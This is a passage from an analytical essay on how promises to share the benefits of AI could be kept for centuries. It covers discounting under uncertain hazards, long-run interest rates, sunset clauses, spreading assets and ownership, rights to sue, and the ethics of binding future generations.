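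*Dynamics of the Long Term Housing Yield* (Bäcker-Peral, Hazell and Mian, 2024) avoids much of this problem by tracking how the price of the same flat changed when its lease was extended, usually by 90 years or more. From over 130,000 extensions, it estimates that the long-run ratio of rent to price, which is roughly *r* − *g*, fell from about 5.3% in the early 2000s to 2.8% by 2023. At 5.3%, rents after the first century make up about 0.5% of a home's value, and at 2.8%, about 6%. *The Time Value of Housing* (Bracke, Pinchbeck and Wyatt, 2017) found a similar figure of around 3% at 100 years from older leases, with higher rates for shorter ones.

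Buyers seem to put some value on benefits a century away, but probably less than the original study suggested. That value can change by a factor of ten in two decades, so it is risky to apply a single discount rate until 2326.

### Seven centuries of interest rates

Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2022), in *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates 1311-2022*, used data on government borrowing since the fourteenth century and found that long-term interest rates, after inflation, have fallen by about 1.7 percentage points a century. When rates moved away from this trend, they typically got halfway back within one to three years.

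Weitzman's formula depends on lasting shocks to interest rates. Cropper and colleagues describe an earlier study of two centuries of American rates. In that study, a random walk, where shocks never fade, fitted better than a model in which rates return to a fixed average. If Rogoff and colleagues are right that shocks fade within a few years, ordinary ups and downs in interest rates do little to lower the certainty-equivalent rate, and the lasting uncertainty is about the trend.

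Extrapolating the trend gives strange results. On 2 December 2026, ten-year American government bonds yielded 2.91% after inflation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). If the rate stayed at 2.9% for 300 years, £1 million due at the end would be worth about £170 today. If the rate instead fell by 1.7 points a century, it would drop below zero around 2197, and the same £1 million would be worth about £350,000 today.

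Lenders seem unlikely to accept negative rates for more than a century. The causes of the decline are also uncertain. Rogoff and colleagues found that for most of history, rates fell while output and population growth rose, the opposite of what simple theories predict. They suggest other possible causes, such as fewer defaults and bonds that were easier to trade, but neither trend could continue forever. NBER's *The Real Interest Rate Decline in Long Historical Perspective* adds that the decline doesn't show up in the last 150 years of data alone.

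### What AI should do to interest rates

Standard theory predicts that faster growth will raise interest rates. The Ramsey formula, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, is

r = δ + ηg.

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* measures how quickly marginal utility falls as people get richer (logarithmic utility has an *η* of 1). *δ* is the rate at which people discount future welfare itself, and it often includes the chance of a catastrophe. If *δ* is zero and *η* is 2, an increase in growth from 2% to 10% would raise the interest rate from 4% to 20%. People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates.

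*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) points out that fear of extinction should raise interest rates too, because people who may not be alive later also have less reason to save. Rates should therefore rise if investors expect AI to go either very well or very badly.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner.

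In a simple version of the standard model, this means that an average release lowered either investors' forecasts of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations in which investors expected faster growth. For example, AI profits might go mostly to rich people who save a lot and want safe bonds, or they might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open ones, which would be odd if investors cared only about how fast AI was improving.

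Economic models also give conflicting predictions about interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) predicted higher rates in the years before AI arrives, as households compete to own more of the future economy.

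Interest rates have risen in 2026. The yield on 30-year American government bonds went from 4.63% in late February to 5.66% in early October and was 5.30% on 23 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) showed that most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September was in real rates rather than expected inflation. In March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet shown up in interest rates, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The rise since then may be partly due to AI, but heavier government borrowing or tighter monetary policy could have had the same effect.

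Over 300 years, a difference of one percentage point in the discount rate changes the present value of a payment by a factor of 20, so it would be useful to know which theory is right. But a chance of very high rates reduces that value less than one might expect. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of raising the interest rate to 20% permanently, and otherwise the rate is 2%. By Weitzman's formula, £1 million due in 300 years is worth about £1,200 today, half of its value at 2%. Discounting at the average rate of 11% would make it worth practically nothing.

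### A promised share of a growing economy

So far the promised payment has been a fixed sum. If a government or company instead promises a share of output, and output grows at *g*, the payment grows at *g* too. The expected value today of the payment in year *t* is exp((*g* − *r* − *h*)*t*) times the current payment, where *h* is the hazard. The total over all future years is 1/(*r* + *h* − *g*) times the current yearly payment if *r* + *h* is greater than *g*. Otherwise the total grows without limit.

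A promise that starts at $1,000 a year shows how suddenly this can happen. The interest rate here is 3%.

| Growth of output | Value if the hazard is 0.1% | If it is 1% | If it is 5% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $91,000 | $50,000 | $17,000 | $53,000 |
| 3% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $373,000 |
| 3.1% | No limit | $111,000 | $20,000 | No limit |

At 3.1% growth, the value in the safest case has no limit, so the average across cases has none either, however unlikely the safest case is. Using the average hazard of 2.03% instead, the value would be only $52,000. If the hazard follows a gamma distribution, which allows rates very close to zero, the expected value has no limit whenever growth even slightly exceeds the interest rate. Hanson's enormous numbers come from the same kind of compounding.

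It is not obvious that growth can stay above the right interest rate, though. In the Ramsey formula, *r* is greater than *g* whenever *η* is at least 1 and *δ* is positive. The British Treasury's 3.5% comes from a *δ* of 1.5%, an *η* of 1 and growth of 2%. A payment that keeps up with the economy therefore loses only 1.5% of its value a year. After 300 years it is still worth 1.1% of today's payment, compared with about 0.003% for a fixed sum. (The Treasury's *δ* already includes some risk of a disaster that wipes out all returns, so *h* should leave that risk out.)

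In Maresca's model, growth of 11% is far above the interest rate on safe assets. But a share of output is risky because it pays least when the economy does badly, and investors in the model demand an extra return of more than 20% for holding shares. Discounting the promise at a rate that includes this premium would keep its value finite.

### Three reasons for caution

Very unlikely cases can account for most of a distant promise's expected value. Suppose growth is one percentage point above the interest rate, and the annual hazard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being 0.1% and is otherwise 5%. The low-hazard case then provides over 99.9% of the expected value of a payment due in 300 years. If the true chance of that case were 1 in 100,000, the expected value would be almost a hundred times smaller, and we could not use the historical record to determine which of the two chances is correct.

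Adjusting for risk can make this worse. In Weitzman's example with an average return of 6%, there is a 0.04% chance that the return will be below 0.5%. But people in that world would have to cut their consumption so much that an extra pound would be worth thousands of times as much to them. With an *η* of 3, the adjustment gives this case about 28% of the weight. (Weitzman's table gives 33%, which doesn't match his formula.) The value of a pound due in 300 years rises from 0.1p to 18p. Weitzman called the model a kind of fable and accepted that a more realistic one wouldn't produce such strong results.

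The recipients may also be rich already. With logarithmic utility, an extra 1% of income adds the same amount to someone's welfare whether their income is $100,000 or, after 300 years of 2% growth, about $40 million. A promised share of output can therefore grow indefinitely in dollars and do no more good each year. Cropper and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.6 for *η*, based on British income taxes. With *η* at 1.6, the share would do less good as people got richer. Andrews and Farboodi consider the extreme case, in which AI lets everyone consume as much as they want. In that case, as in human extinction, a further payment would be worth nothing.

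However, this reasoning uses the growth of average consumption, and the people who need a benefit-sharing promise may not share in that growth. If machines replace their work and they own nothing, they could stay poor even in an economy that has grown a thousandfold. The right discount rate for them depends on how fast their own consumption grows. If it doesn't grow, the Ramsey formula reduces to *δ*, and a distant payment is worth far more than interest rates suggest.

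A promise can have a very high expected value and still be unlikely to pay. If output grows by 5% a year and the interest rate is 3%, the payment due in year 300 under the promise with three possible hazards has an expected present value of about 106 times today's payment. But there is a 74% chance that nobody receives anything that year. For the payment due in year 1,000, the expected present value is about 60 million times today's payment, and the chance of getting nothing is 88%.

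Backup trusts also help less if they share an unknown hazard, even without common shocks. Suppose each of ten trusts is equally likely to have an annual hazard of 0.1%, 1% or 5%, and the trusts fail independently once their hazards are set. If each trust's hazard is drawn separately, there is a 95% chance that at least one trust lasts 300 years. If all ten have the same hazard, perhaps because they all depend on how future governments treat trusts, the chance is only 47%.

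## Terms that make a promise last longer

A promise kept at once can't be broken later. Anyone drafting a promise today therefore has to decide how much the company or government should hand over now, before working out how to protect later payments.

### Paying now or later

Paying now prevents repudiation, because the promisor has nothing left to refuse. Suppose a company can give someone $1,000 today or promise a larger sum, *Y*, in year *t*. The recipient could invest the $1,000 at a return of *r* and have $1,000 × exp(*rt*) by then. The promise pays out only if it survives, so its expected value is *Y* × S(*t*). The two are equal when

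Y = 1,000 × exp(rt)/S(t).

With a constant hazard of *h*, this becomes 1,000 × exp((r + h)t). At a 4% return and a 0.5% hazard, the company would have to promise about $3,900 in 30 years, $90,000 in a century or $729 million in 300 years. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 5%, the average chance of survival over a century is 43%, and the break-even promise is $128,000.

If the company promises shares instead of cash, the return drops out of the calculation, because a share earns the same whoever holds it. Giving away 1% of the company today is then equivalent to promising exp(*ht*)% of it in *t* years. At a 2% hazard, the equivalent promise is 1.8% of the company in 30 years and 403% in 300 years, so even a promise to give away the whole company in 300 years would be worth less than 1% of it now.

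A trust that invests on its recipients' behalf has to earn enough more than they could themselves to make up for its extra risk of failure. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* describes giving $10 billion to poor people who invest it in a global share fund. At 7% a year, they would have $8.68 trillion by 2126. They would probably spend most of it and leave little for their great-grandchildren, which is the usual objection, but very poor people have good reasons to spend money now. Recipients can also lose their savings to a government, as people in Argentina did. If their risk of loss is as high as the trust's, keeping the money in the trust adds no risk.

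The main drawback of paying early is that the promisor has to give before it knows whether it will be rich. Handing over shares is a reasonable compromise, since an unprofitable company can do it without spending cash, and the shares become valuable only if the company succeeds. American tax law encourages donors to give to a foundation but doesn't encourage the foundation to spend the gift, because donors can typically deduct its full value immediately, whenever the foundation spends it (Galle 2016, *Pay It Forward?*).

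### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause sets a date by which a fund must spend all its money. In 1928 Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, told his foundation to spend everything within 25 years of his death. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald’s Crusade*, he thought permanent funds became bureaucratic and their trustees liked to hoard money. He expected later generations to "provide for their own needs as they arise". JTA's *J. D. B. News Letter* reported that he also opposed any plan to "inject the great fortunes of today into the affairs of the nation" 500 or 1,000 years later. His foundation, which helped build thousands of schools for Black children in the American South, closed in 1948, well before the deadline.

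A deadline reduces purpose drift and leaves less time for expropriation, but the yearly payout matters more. Suppose the hazard *h* is 2% a year. A fund that spends itself down evenly over 25 years delivers on average 79% of its value to beneficiaries, with payments discounted at the fund's rate of return. A perpetual fund that pays out a share *p* of its assets each year delivers *p*/(*p* + *h*), which is 71% at the 5% legal minimum for American foundations. A fund that saves everything for 300 years before paying out delivers 0.2%.

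A fund that closes after a set period leaves nothing for later generations. Harvard's president, A. Lawrence Lowell, told Rosenwald that he was less certain they would be as generous as people were then. Rosenwald's argument also depends on people in the future having money of their own. If machines eliminated most wages in 40 years, a fund that closed after 25 would miss the people who needed it most. A drafter could start the fund's term when wages fall below a set share of national income, but someone would have to measure that share honestly.

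Heather Higgins argues in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?* that a time limit on foundations is the only effective protection against drift. In the same volume, Michael Joyce prefers legal, cultural and political pressure to a government-imposed limit. The U.S. Senate rejected a compulsory 25-year limit in 1969, according to Mintz and Hagle's *Perpetuity or Bust*. Most foundations remain perpetual, but the Gates Foundation decided in 2025 to spend all its money within 20 years.

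### Spreading the assets

Dividing a fund among several countries reduces the risk that one government takes everything. Suppose a trust puts a fifth of its money in each of five jurisdictions, and each part has an independent 0.5% yearly risk of total loss. Each part has a 22% chance of lasting 300 years, so the expected surviving share is 22%, the same as for a single fund. But the chance that at least one part survives is

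1 − (1 − 0.22)^5 = 72%.

The chance that all five survive is about 1 in 1,800. The most likely result, with a 41% chance, is that exactly one survives, holding a fifth of the original money (ignoring investment returns).

Events that destroy all five parts at once remove much of the gain. In the table, each part still has a total hazard of 0.5%, but some of that hazard comes from such events.

| Hazard from common shocks | Hazard from separate failures | Chance that something survives 300 years |
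|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 62% |
| 0.25% | 0.25% | 45% |
| 0.4% | 0.1% | 30% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 22% |

When common shocks account for half of the hazard, even a hundred jurisdictions would raise the chance only from 45% to 47%. Choosing countries that are unlikely to fall to the same war or revolution would be more useful.

The trust could also let its surviving parts replace a lost one. If they redivided the remaining money equally among five countries after each failure, each failure would take a fifth of it. About seven or eight separate failures would occur in 300 years, leaving roughly a fifth of the original money. The beneficiaries would be almost certain to keep something, rather than having a 22% chance of keeping everything, provided that no shock hit several countries at once and governments let the money leave.

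Five sets of trustees cost more than one and could drift in five directions. The arrangement also offers little protection if all five hold shares in the same company. Rosenwald's foundation owned only Sears stock, which fell from $190 a share in October 1929 to $10 in June 1932, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rosenwald Fund a Precursor of the Gates Foundation*. The OpenAI Foundation could avoid that danger by selling some of its shares, but it would then have less influence over the company and receive less of the profit if AI succeeded.

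### Spreading the ownership

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes to reduce the risk of expropriation by giving powerful people around the world a financial reason to oppose it. One or more companies would develop AGI under a host government's safety rules, and investors everywhere, including rival governments, could buy shares. In one example, shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes. Anyone could buy one-vote shares, but only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy shares with more votes.

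The company would also be hard to seize. It could keep data centres and some intellectual property abroad, and its American data centres could need regular coded messages from other countries to keep running. If nine countries held keys and the machines needed four messages, the machines would stop if six or more countries stayed silent. As with citizens' kill switches, stopping them would cost the shareholders their own income.

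Bostrom thinks property law may be a firmer basis than a treaty for a promise to share AI's benefits. Congress can override a treaty, as it did with the Seneca, but the U.S. Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. The United States has also dropped less formal agreements quickly. During the Second World War, Roosevelt agreed with Churchill that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946.

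The history of nationalisation gives mixed support for the idea. The hundreds of companies seized in the 1960s and 1970s were foreign-owned, so foreign shareholders alone are poor protection. Domestic shareholders probably matter more. Bostrom compares them to the prominent local families whom multinationals bring in as partners in countries with unreliable courts. But even domestic shareholders may not be enough, as Argentina's pension savers found.

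The benefits can also be shared very unequally even if many people own shares. Bostrom estimates a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the figure would be 0.96, because almost 96% of the world's people would have nothing. However, the comparison assumes that people would own AI shares in the same proportions as other shares, and founders and early investors currently hold much of the leading companies. People with no savings would get nothing directly under either arrangement. Bostrom acknowledges this and suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them.

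Bostrom holds the proposal tentatively and intends it for the years before superintelligence. It would not stop rival countries from building their own AI or the host government from restricting sales abroad. AI companies may also be more tempting to seize than weapons makers, since they could earn enormous profits with few employees.

Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, groups the criticisms into doubts about whether the model would work, whether it would do enough, and whether its side effects would be acceptable. One doubt is whether even the United States can credibly promise not to nationalise AI companies. Bostrom replies that strong demand for American bonds shows investors still trust the government. That is some evidence, but the government needs to keep borrowing from bondholders and may not need an AI company's shareholders.

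Wei Dai, who turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, objects that the model rewards founders and early investors who made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom answers that these founders and investors followed the existing rules, and that governments could still tax them more, perhaps by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on incomes above $1 trillion. A tax near 100% would violate the model, but a government could stop short of that and still take much of the value without admitting that it had expropriated anyone.

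Another commenter worries that whoever controls a company could build an AI that favours them over the other shareholders. Bostrom replies that officials running a government project could do the same. His reply is a fair defence of the model against nationalisation, but it doesn't reduce the risk to small shareholders.

### Who can sue, and for how long

Clear rights to sue reduce repudiation and drift, but they also lead to more lawsuits, including some bad ones. A drafter can name several enforcers in different countries and pay their legal costs from the fund, so that the promisor can't escape enforcement by befriending one of them. Owning shares can also give a fund for the public the right to sue. In Delaware, shareholders can sue a listed public benefit corporation (a company with a legal duty to balance profit with a public mission) for neglecting that duty if together they hold at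 least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The fund could easily meet that threshold.

Time limits on suing are a separate problem, as Musk found when he sued OpenAI too late. Yearly instalments help, because each missed payment is usually a new breach with its own deadline. Delaware also lets the parties to a written contract involving at least $100,000 agree on a period of up to 20 years for bringing a claim. That is still short for a promise meant to last centuries, so the promisor should also have to publish accounts every year. These terms would make the promisor keep records for longer and face claims over decisions its current managers didn't make.

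### Changing the terms without losing the purpose

A promise becomes obsolete if its terms are too rigid, and can drift from its original purpose if they are too loose. Around 1850, Bryan Mullanphy of St. Louis left money to help travellers on their way to settle the American West. The railways soon made the trust pointless, but changing it took seven court cases over more than 30 years, according to Higgins.

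In 1961 Marie Robertson gave Princeton University money to train students for government service. Princeton later used some of it to train students for other public-service work, and her family sued. Under a 2008 settlement, Princeton agreed to put $50 million into a new foundation and pay $40 million of the family's legal costs.

In *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, Lechterman (2023) uses these two cases to separate mistakes about facts from disagreements about values. Mullanphy failed to foresee the railways. Robertson may have thought that governments should do more of their own work, and events can't prove that wrong. Lechterman would let later generations change a trust that rests on a plainly false belief, but not a trust whose values they merely disagree with.

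Many American states have widened cy-près so that courts can also change terms that have become impractical or wasteful, but someone with an interest in the trust still has to bring a case. Lechterman prefers automatic reviews at fixed intervals, an idea that goes back to the philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill feared that officials would raid trusts to cover budget shortfalls, so he would have let them change only obsolete terms and required any new purpose to be close to the old one.

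Each review gives someone an opportunity to divert the money. Suppose a promise has a 0.5% yearly risk of becoming obsolete, and holding a review every 50 years halves that risk. The reviews are worth having if each has less than about a 12% chance of letting someone divert the money.

A drafter can lower that chance by fixing who benefits and what share they get, while leaving the method open. Franklin instead fixed the method, specifying the size of the loans and the age of the borrowers. The terms could also require an independent body's consent to any change, forbid returning money to the promisor, and delay changes for ten years. If trustees could serve for only six years, as most of Rosenwald's could, those who voted for a change would usually be gone before it took effect. The delay would also slow the response to an emergency.

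### Should anyone bind people in 2326?

Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no rights over it. He thought laws should expire after 19 years and that no generation should leave its debts to the next. Lechterman adds that people alive today can tolerate one another's charitable projects because each can start their own. People in 2326 will not be able to start projects that affect us.

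Lechterman argues that later generations have reason to respect old trusts if doing so leaves those generations better off. Most trusts supply only part of the money for charity, have little effect on basic rights, and have to give way to new laws. But a fund that owned half of every large AI company might supply most of the income of people who could no longer earn wages, and its founders' views would then matter far more than Mullanphy's did.

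Unconditional cash payments avoid much of this problem because the recipients decide what is useful. They still bind whoever has to pay, which seems easier to defend when a trust has owned the shares from the start than when a government commits its future taxpayers. The power to override a promise puts it at risk but also makes it acceptable to bind later generations, so removing that power would strengthen Jefferson's objection.

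### Five forms compared

These ratings are rough judgements and assume competent drafting.

| Form | Paid up front | Assets spread | Ownership spread | Enforcement | Changing the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Weak: the promisor keeps everything | Weak: depends on one promisor | Weak: beneficiaries own nothing | Weak: usually nobody can sue | Weak: the promisor can change it alone |
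| Contract | Weak: payment comes later | Fair: several firms can sign | Weak: beneficiaries own only a claim, if that | Fair: a named recipient can sue | Fair: needs both sides, who may collude |
| Trust holding equity | Strong: the trust owns the shares | Fair: strong if it sells some and invests elsewhere | Weak: one large block | Fair: mostly up to the attorney general | Fair: courts can adapt it, slowly |
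| Public fund | Strong once the state has paid in | Strong if it invests abroad | Fair: citizens own it only through the state | Weak: the state can change the law | Fair: easy to adapt and easy to raid |
| Directly held shares | Strong: people own them now | Fair: owners can diversify if they may sell | Strong: many separate owners | Strong: owners can sue | Strong for current owners, but those born later depend on inheritance |
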